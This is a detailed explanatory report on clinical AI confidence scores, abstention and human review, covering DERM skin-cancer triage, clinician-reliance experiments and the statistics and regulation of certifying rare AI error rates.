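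That figure should also be compared with a baseline. Only about 6% of urgent referrals in the UK turn out to be skin cancer, so a program that cleared everyone would be right 94% of the time. In an independent analysis, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues pooled the company's data and found that DERM caught 96.1% of malignant lesions and correctly cleared 65.4% of the rest. If 6% of lesions are malignant, about 0.4% of cleared lesions would be cancers, twice the rate that the company's figure suggests.

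Trial data in the same assessment look even worse. DERM would have discharged about half of the patients, and around 1% of people would have gone home with a malignant lesion. If that 1% is a share of all patients, the rate among those discharged is about 2%. Most of the missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, so each miss is much less harmful than a missed melanoma. The three estimates differ by a factor of ten, probably because they involve different patients and count different cancers. A hospital must know which estimate fits its own clinic before it can apply the threshold rule.

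NICE, which advises the NHS in England on new treatments and technologies, has been more cautious than the European certificate. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows NHS clinics to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The clinics must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. NICE also lists professional review as a safeguard that clinics can add for other patients when necessary, partly because many patients and clinicians dislike the idea of discharge without human review.

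NICE's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit and cost of that extra review. If 60 of 1,000 urgent lesions are cancers, DERM alone might catch 95% of them, according to NICE, and professional review could raise this to around 98%. Review would then find about two of the three cancers that DERM had missed. At the clearance rate that Walton and colleagues found, reviewers would have to look at about 620 lesions that DERM had cleared. The company charges £17 for each review by its own dermatologist, so the reviews would cost about £10,500, or somewhat under £6,000 for each extra cancer found.

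The fee is a smaller burden than the discharges that reviewers overturn. At two NHS trusts, they overturned between 40% and 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, 250 to 310 of the 620 patients discharged here would go back into the urgent pathway to find cancer in about two of them. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different studies, but it suggests that reviewers who see a "harmless" result without any measure of its reliability are cautious and undo much of the automation. With a trustworthy uncertainty score for each lesion, reviewers could check only the 50 or 100 least certain discharges instead of all 620.

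Better scores would help less with patients DERM cannot assess. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, for example because they are covered by hair or are on the palms, soles or nails. The software has not been shown to work on such lesions, so a high confidence score for one of them would mean little.

NICE requires a professional to review every DERM result for people with black or brown skin, including high-confidence results. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, and the two main studies included almost no one with black skin. DERM may already be accurate for people with black or brown skin, since it missed none of their cancers in the company's recent data. But refining the score will not remove the review requirement, because NICE would still have too few cancers in this group to check the score against.

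## How do people decide when an AI shows its confidence or abstains?

Reviewers overturned nearly half of DERM's discharges, which shows that people do not always accept a machine's decisions. The value of a reliability signal therefore depends on how people react to it. A reviewer who sees a confidence score, or a notice that the machine has abstained, may make different errors from one who sees neither.

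Designers can use an AI's confidence estimates in three ways. For example, software that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray can show the doctor every probability and leave every decision to the doctor. It can hide the estimates that are probably wrong and tell the doctor it has done so. Or it can decide the cases in which it is nearly certain and pass the rest to the doctor. Experiments so far mostly favour automating the confident cases, though the best evidence comes from people checking facts, not treating patients.

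### Showing confidence with every output

If people combined information perfectly, seeing an AI's probability could never make their decisions worse on average, because they would give it only the weight it deserved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with only the image and sometimes with the AI's probability for each possible disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

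The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance, while having the clinical history did. The AI's average effect was zero because its probabilities helped radiologists when it was highly confident and hurt their performance when it was uncertain. The probabilities also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident.

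Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow raises both the radiologist's suspicion of pneumonia and the AI's probability, treating the two as independent counts the shadow twice. In their model, giving good advice too little weight reduces its benefit, but only double counting can make the advice harmful.

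In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were even more reluctant to follow the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 decisions (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 (86%). The advice therefore corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 right answers wrong. Copying the AI every time would have corrected 1,384 and made 569 wrong, though that balance depends on the accuracy of the AI in the experiment.

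Other clinicians follow wrong advice too readily. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the right one and 40% when it suggested a wrong one. Some of that gap may exist because cases that mislead software are also hard for people. The clinicians also felt somewhat more confident with the AI switched on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. The developers plan to show the model's certainty beside its label in the next version.

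Automation bias and automation neglect can occur in the same person. The dermatologists ended up wrong in 14% of the decisions where they had started out right and the AI was wrong. When they had started out wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction in only 10% of decisions. They changed their answers too rarely overall, and the changes they made were not reliably improvements. A confidence score ought to help people judge which advice should change their minds.

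The few recent clinical studies of AI confidence do not yet show that displaying it helps physicians judge when to trust the AI. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, their rating of the outlines rose from 3.4 to 3.7, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. But a good display should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, and these averages would look the same if the physicians had become less critical of every outline.

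*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* raises a similar worry. In the study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, in 9.7% of readings, but their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain part of the increase. If the AI's output does make residents surer of readings they leave unchanged, it will also make them surer of some wrong ones and less likely to ask a colleague.

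### Showing a set of possible answers

Software can also express doubt without a percentage, by showing a conformal prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with members of the public. Participants named objects photographed from awkward angles, picked the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, a second always saw the model's three likeliest answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of help so that both contained the true answer about equally often. In the object task, the rates were 95% and 94%.

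In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets that always had three answers, though they weren't always faster than people without help. Varying the size of the sets therefore seems useful. But the conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so some of the gain may have come from seeing fewer wrong options rather than from knowing how uncertain the model was. No group saw a single answer with a probability, so a hospital can't use the trial to choose between that display and conformal sets.

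Experts may find the sets less helpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels that several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes. A specialist will notice an implausible option that a member of the public might miss, and may then take the rest of the list less seriously.

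Another proposal, which Cresswell and colleagues attribute to Straitouri and others, lets people choose only from the set. This prevents them from picking an answer that the model has good reason to exclude, but it guarantees an error whenever the set lacks the true answer, which can happen in one case in twenty at a 95% target. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against concluding from any single experiment which target works best for people. It suggests reversing the usual priorities by first requiring that the sets be useful to the person deciding, for instance by limiting their size, and then making them contain the true answer as often as that requirement allows.

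### Hiding the outputs that are probably wrong

If people can't ignore bad advice, the software could withhold it. Developers usually test this idea on past data by combining the machine's results on the cases it would answer with people's earlier results on the rest. This calculation assumes that people who know the machine has abstained decide as they would have without a machine.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read written cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. They judged whether each condition was present and whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids,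 respectively). An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

Every clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all the AI's scores, while the other half saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the signal was far better than any real one. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, on which the model was right only about 10% of the time, and showed the other 107, on which it was right about 91% of the time. They deliberately included a few correct scores among the 28, since no real mechanism is perfect.

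The following results are for the 28 unreliable scores only.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

These figures come from the 2026 revision. The first version showed a similar pattern, with accuracy at 66% without AI, 56% with wrong output and 64% with that output withheld. Withholding wrong output eliminated the extra false alarms but none of the extra misses. In relative terms, clinicians missed 35% more treatments and 18% more diagnoses when the output was withheld than when they had no AI, though only the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. That rise means about 11 more patients went without treatment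 out of every 100 who needed it, as many as when clinicians saw the wrong output.

The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily. For correct treatment decisions, they run from 47% to 75% without AI, from 36% to 65% with the score shown, and from 40% to 69% with it withheld. The drop from 62% to 50% is clear despite the overlap, because much of the width comes from some patients being harder than others, which affects all three conditions alike, and the analysis adjusts for the patient and the clinician. The recovery from 50% to 55% is less certain, because the researchers tested each AI condition against the cases without AI but didn't test the two AI conditions against each other.

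Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could also have contributed to the misses. But the same clinicians, in the group with abstention, improved from 76% to 83% correct treatment decisions on the 107 scores that everyone saw, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause. Weighting the two sets of scores by their size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown, and 77% with the unreliable ones withheld. Abstention may still have been the wrong choice for these patients despite its higher accuracy, since Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that undertreating this condition can be more harmful than overtreating it.

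### Why "the model defers to you" may count as evidence

Before continuing, clinicians in the abstention group had to tick a statement that the AI might or might not think the patient had the condition and that they should judge for themselves. They still treated less, possibly because they read the missing score as a weak "no", assuming that software that found pneumonia would have reported it. Another possible reason is that the displayed scores made the other conditions come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder when a score was missing (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI).

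It is a mistake to read an abstention as a "no". With a calibrated system, an abstention can be evidence that the patient has the disease. About 22% of the patients in the model's data had heart failure, so if a calibrated system abstains when its probability is close to 50%, a patient on whom it abstains is more than twice as likely as the average patient to have heart failure. In this experiment, an abstention did not indicate higher risk either, because the withheld scores were mostly wrong. The clinicians could not tell what an abstention implied.

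Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points with abstention among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups properly.

The effect may also be specific to partial abstention. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their result with a conservation study by Bondi and others, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. When software hides one score out of three, the gap is conspicuous and the other two scores also draw attention.

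### Automating the confident cases

Whether a person should review a case depends on how well that person does after seeing the AI's estimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures this with V(x), the chance that a person correctly classifies a statement as true or false after seeing x, a calibrated probability that the statement is true.

The machine alone would answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Automation is better wherever

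V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

A person who weighed the evidence correctly would never fall below this line, because they could always copy the machine. If V(x) falls below it, people are overruling the machine too often, and even a free review makes the result worse. In the threshold rule, 1 − V(x) is the reviewer's error rate after the signal has influenced them.

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each checked 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, and beside each statement they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and they earned money for correct answers. Their average accuracy was 73.5%, and GPT-4o's was 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on the probability GPT-4o gave. When it gave about 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, well above the AI's accuracy. When it gave about 81%, they were right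 79% of the time, slightly below it. People and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 33% and 69%, so the AI should decide alone whenever its probability is outside that range.

A machine with 70% confidence would fall below every threshold in the earlier sections. It is good enough in this study because the alternative is an amateur who does no better, and because all errors are treated as equally bad.

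The researchers used V(x) to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them on a new group of participants in September 2024.

| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people get no individual probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
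| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. They rely on the assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on the policy behind it. The largest error, in the last row, probably arose because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easy for people.

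Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with having people decide every case with the AI's probability shown. Showing people the probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is almost flat in the middle of the range, so people did about equally well whether the AI gave 45% or 60%. Human time averaged about 45 seconds per statement when people decided everything with the AI's help, 20 seconds when they decided only the uncertain cases with its help, and 16 seconds when they decided those cases without it.

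Participants fell below the line mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was 100% confident than when it was 50% confident, but this did little harm to their judgement.

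### What a better model leaves for people

Because V(x) describes people rather than the AI, it can also be used to estimate results for newer models. The August 2026 version of the fact-checking study applies it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best mixed design would send 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. With GPT-4o, the mixed design sent 45.5% to people and improved accuracy by more than two percentage points over the model alone. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83%, a quarter more errors than Sol makes alone.

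This result comes from a calculation rather than a trial. It assumes that people would react to 80% from the new model as they did to 80% from the old one, and that the new model's uncertain cases are no harder for them. The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels, so its true error rate may be nearer 5% than 14%. Bad labels lower people's scores too, so they affect the comparison less than the scores themselves.

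*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, used ultrasound examinations of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, each assessed by about 14 doctors, to calculate what would happen if AI handled the cases it was certain about and a doctor handled the rest. The combination beat both the AI and the doctors. On images from unfamiliar machines, it scored about 4% higher than either while using 75% less of the doctors' time. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse. That point varied widely, with one method doing best when the AI kept 60% of cases and another when it kept 95%. In unfamiliar settings, the AI needed more help from doctors.

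The doctors had made those assessments without knowing that any AI had declined the case. The calculation therefore assumes that knowing this would not have changed their assessments. That assumption failed for respiratory patients, so a real system might do worse, particularly at catching disease.

### From lay fact-checkers to experts

Professionals and amateurs both give an AI's estimate too little influence, but for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues compare their fact-checkers with the radiologists using a simple formula, where x is the AI's probability, s is the person's own, and p is the one the person settles on:

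log odds(p) = b × log odds(x) + c × log odds(s).

If the two sources are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the correct weights are b = 1 and c = 1. The fact-checkers' weights were about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves, and the radiologists' were about 0.26 and 0.87. If the AI gives 90% and the person's own estimate is 30%, the correct combined estimate is 79%. The fact-checker would arrive at 60% and the radiologist at 46%, so the radiologist would conclude that the disease is probably absent.

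The radiologist experiment nonetheless led to a similar conclusion about design. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases would go to radiologists with access to that probability if they combined the information correctly, so training could change which arrangement is best.

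The cut-offs do not carry over to experts such as radiologists. Experts are usually right more often than amateurs, which raises V(x) and shrinks the range in which automation does better. The radiologists also had clinical histories that the AI lacked, and these improved their diagnoses. Because misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, a hospital would need at least two versions of V(x), one for patients who have the disease and one for those who don't. A hospital that used a single accuracy figure could easily overlook a rise in missed treatments like the one among the respiratory patients.

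### Agreement on confident cases, conflict over uncertain ones

The evidence is fairly consistent that people do little to improve a trustworthy, highly confident AI output and often make it worse. The evidence is mixed on what to tell people when the AI is less confident or abstains. Showing fact-checkers the AI's uncertain estimates made almost no difference, but radiologists did worse when they saw such estimates. Clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed more treatments than clinicians working without AI.

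The wording may explain part of the difference. Fact-checkers who got no probability for each statement still learned that 57% of the statements passed to them were true, and they performed as predicted. The clinicians read only that the model deferred to them. A message such as "about 40% of patients on whom the model abstains have pneumonia" would leave clinicians less to guess, and researchers could easily test it against the current message.

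Software could also leave uncertain cases to the doctor without disclosing that it had assessed them, so the doctor would have no abstention to interpret. This works when the software abstains on a whole case, but if it withholds the score for only one of three conditions, the doctor can see that a score is missing. Hiding all three scores would prevent this, but clinicians would lose the accurate scores that helped them with the other conditions.

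The experiments also give conflicting results on whether displaying confidence helps when law or custom requires a person to decide every case. Fact-checkers gained 3.5 points from seeing the AI's probability, while radiologists gained nothing on average. For fact-checkers, three levels of probability worked as well as exact figures, so a simple display may be enough. Because people underreact to the probability, exaggerating it, such as showing 95% when the truth is 90%, could help at first. But according to the fact-checking study, people may learn that the numbers are inflated, and the benefit would then wear off.

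An organisation can measure V(x) for its own staff by recording how often they are right at each displayed probability. This was easy in the fact-checking experiment because the important range was 50% to 80%, where errors are common. If a machine may act alone only above 98.5%, the hospital has to find out whether its doctors are right 98% or 99% of the time on those cases. In 300 cases, the difference is six errors versus three, which chance could easily produce.

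## How much evidence would show that a signal is reliable enough?

A developer who wants software to act without human review is claiming that its outputs above some confidence threshold are wrong at most once in N, where N might be 100, 1,000 or 100,000. A regulator can test the claim by checking a sample of those outputs against the correct answers and counting the errors. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to N, and for very rare errors it is more than a single hospital can supply.

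### The rule of three

Let π be the true error rate among outputs above the threshold, and suppose that the cases are independent. Each output is right with probability 1 − π, so all n outputs in a test are right with probability (1 − π)^n. If the test finds no errors, π could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time:

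(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A shortcut works for larger tests. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − π) is close to −π when π is small. The bound is therefore

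π ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it gives an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that never appeared in the trials, both overall and within age or sex groups.

If a system makes no errors in a test of 3,000 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in the test. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

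All 3,000 cases must be above the threshold. If only 20% of cases are, the system has to process 15,000 cases to get 3,000. To support the same claim about a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, it has to process 300,000, assuming the subgroup's cases are above the threshold equally often.

| Claimed maximum error rate | Error-free cases above the threshold | Cases processed if 20% pass | Cases processed for a 5% subgroup |
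|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, as in the earlier invented example | 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 30 million |

Only the cases in the second column need a confirmed answer, so the test takes less work than the last two columns suggest. But enough of those cases can be hard to find. UK clinics, for example, see very few skin cancers in people with black or brown skin. If software caught all five such cancers in a test, the exact formula would still allow a miss rate of up to 45%. Confirming aviation's limit of 2 in 10 million per approach this way would take 15 million error-free approaches, so engineers rely on a model of satellite faults instead.

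A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 makes half the errors that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A fairer test uses more cases and allows some errors. Allowing one error raises the number of cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to 6,300. With about 19,500 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, the 1-in-2,000 system would pass roughly four times in five, and a system worse than 1 in 1,000 would still pass less than 5% of the time.

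The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the larger the test has to be. In the first section's example, the signal released 6,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, and the limit was 1.5%. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is below the limit, the organisation would have to check about 3,300 cases, more than half of those released. At 10 per check, this would use up 33,000 of the 60,000 that automation saved.

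### Finding the true answers

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), recommends comparing AI outputs with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible. It also accepts a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging.

A radiologist's report is easy to obtain but not accurate enough to test the stricter claims. If one report in 200 is wrong, then 3,000 reports contain about 15 mistakes, and perfect software would appear to make about 15 errors. Experts can recheck every disagreement, which removes these false errors but, as in the Würzburg and NHS studies, doesn't reveal mistakes that the software and the radiologist both make.

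Outcomes are better evidence, but they arrive late. Doctors don't biopsy a woman whose mammogram looks normal, so they judge whether the result was right by whether cancer appears before her next screening, often two or three years later. If the developer releases a new version every three months, the version that read her mammogram will be eight releases behind after two years.

### When errors share a cause

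The rule of three fails if errors tend to occur together. Suppose the 3,000 error-free cases come from ten hospitals, and errors happen only where the software doesn't suit the local scanners. The sample size is then effectively ten, not 3,000. With n = 10, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so the software could be unsuitable for about a quarter of all hospitals.

The connection between cases is usually weaker than that. A standard correction divides the number of cases by

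1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases from each hospital and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly results within one hospital go together. With 300 cases from each of ten hospitals and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 4. The 3,000 cases are worth about 750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Taking 30 cases from each of 100 hospitals brings the bound back down to 0.13%. A regulator should therefore care about the number of sites, scanners and months in a test as well as the number of cases.

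### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification scheme that separates choosing an acceptable level of risk from testing whether a system stays within it. They point out that the major regulatory frameworks for AI call for evidence of safety without setting a numerical limit on risk.

In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the domain of inputs that the system must handle, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive δ from the system, so Levy and Perl want the authority to justify its choice publicly and let the people affected contest it.

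The second stage is a statistical test with two tools that Levy developed with other colleagues:

1. RoMA starts with one input that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of it.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. If these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would produce a wrong answer.
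4. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images with a pedestrian, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system receives a certificate if the resulting upper bound is at most δ. Testers need access to its confidence scores but not its internal workings, so an outside body could test a commercial product.

The certificate covers a system over a whole domain, so it doesn't show whether a particular output is right. As an earlier section explained, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual patient. The failure rate for some group within the domain can also be well above the average. Levy and Perl exclude fairness, explainability and inputs from outside the domain, and suggest a separate monitor that detects such inputs and switches the system to a safe fallback.

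The first stage seems to me much stronger than the second.

The test starts only with inputs the system already classifies correctly, so it measures how often small disturbances turn right answers into wrong ones. Software that confidently misses a whole type of tumour could pass, because the test would exclude those scans.

The margin for sampling error is also very large. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that makes few assumptions about the data, and it requires at least ln(1/α)/(2δ²) inputs, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. For a δ of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 5%, that is about 1.5 million inputs, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and a δ of one in a billion, which would require 2.3 billion billion images at the 99% confidence they mention. They acknowledge that the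 inequality is very conservative, and they describe the steps of the braking example without reporting any measurements.

The bell curve adds further uncertainty because rare failures lie far out in its tail, where there are few samples to check its shape. In one comparison with exact counts for a language model, RoMA's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for most purposes, but it is larger than a 1-in-1,000 limit, which is 0.1 percentage points. A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with a direct count of errors among outputs above the threshold.

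### What makes a certificate invalid

The count is valid only if the developer chooses the threshold without looking at the test results, or uses a method that corrects for trying several options. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of signal and threshold, each selecting a different set of 3,000 cases with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. Each combination has a 5% chance of showing no errors. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one combination shows none, and the developer can submit that one.

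Repeated attempts cause the same problem. Levy and Perl suggest that a developer whose system fails could retrain it on the weak points and apply again. Even with fresh test data each time, a system exactly at the limit would have a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Reusing the same data would be worse, because the developer could train the system to pass that particular test. The authority therefore needs to fix the threshold along with δ and ε, keep the test cases secret and count failed attempts.

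Updates can invalidate a certificate even when the AI stays the same. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software tripled the AI's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The site had to calibrate a new threshold. In another case, the update was to an AI tool that measures lung nodules. The two versions disagreed about the number of nodules on 80% of the scans both had analysed. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Running two versions on the same scans is an easy way to detect changes in output because it doesn't require the correct answers, but it can't show which version is right.

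Levy and Perl would require a new test after every material update. US law is more flexible about approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA and then make the planned changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. Even with such a plan, a claim about rare errors still needs evidence from the new version. Some manufacturers may not know they have a new version, because their product runs on a general-purpose model that another company can change.

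Changes in which patients a hospital scans can have the same effect, even without an update. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) says that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

### What regulators and professional bodies propose

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to make testing a representative sample practical. The agency is considering benchmarks modelled on how doctors qualify, followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. One of the ten proposed benchmark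 elements covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and treats false confidence as a safety failure, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance.

The FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring after a device is on the market: repeating the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for signs of drift (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights the possibility that the agency would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

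The rule of three is a reason to make that exchange, because few developers can collect 300,000 cases before they have any customers. But under the exchange, patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also writes that sample size is a difficulty the paper does not resolve.

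None of this is policy yet. The FDA describes its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Comments are due by 19 October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

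Some manufacturers want less change and, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, pointed to the quality systems they already run, which include procedures for feedback and complaints. But complaints are a poor way to find confident errors. If software wrongly clears a scan that nobody else reads, there may be no reason to complain until the patient becomes ill.

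Professional bodies expect hospitals to do much of the testing and monitoring. The American College of Radiology advises imaging practices to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before using it and monitor it for drift. The Royal College of Radiologists gives similar advice but lets each department decide how often to run audits and how large to make them. Its hypothetical example of a warning sign is a rise in the rate of disagreement between AI and radiologists from 3% to 8% between two audits.

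The Royal College's sample audit for software that detects collapsed lungs would not work for cases that nobody reviews. The simple version checks only the films that the software flagged, not the ones it cleared. The more thorough version compares the software's results with radiologists' reports, which don't exist for films that no radiologist has read. Hospitals aren't the only organisations that lack a suitable method. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes practitioners repeatedly asking for guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment.

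### Random audits of automated cases

A hospital could fill this gap by sending a random sample of its automated cases to a careful reviewer who doesn't know what the software decided. The sample comes from the same patients, scanners and software version that the claim covers, so the hospital doesn't have to assume that old test data still apply.

Suppose a hospital lets software handle 20,000 cases a year alone and audits 5% of them, or 1,000. If the audits find no errors in a year, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes three such years, which is longer than many software versions last. A network of 100 such hospitals would collect the same 3,000 audits in 11 days. But the combined figure could hide one hospital where the software works badly, and supporting the same claim for any single hospital would still take three years of its own audits.

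Audits also take time to reveal a new fault. If the true error rate jumped to 1 in 100, the hospital would need about 300 audits, or nearly four months, to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. By then the software would have handled 6,000 cases and made about 60 errors. Finding one error in 300 audits wouldn't prove that anything had changed, since a system exactly at the 1-in-1,000 limit would produce at least one about 26% of the time.

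Hospitals can improve on a uniform 5% audit rate. They can run the software silently at first, as the NHS chest X-ray study did, so that collecting early evidence puts no patient at risk, then audit most automated cases and reduce the share as error-free results accumulate. They can also sample more heavily from small patient groups and from cases just above the threshold, and correct for this when they calculate the overall rate. They must still audit some of the most confident cases, because checking only the doubtful ones would miss confident errors.

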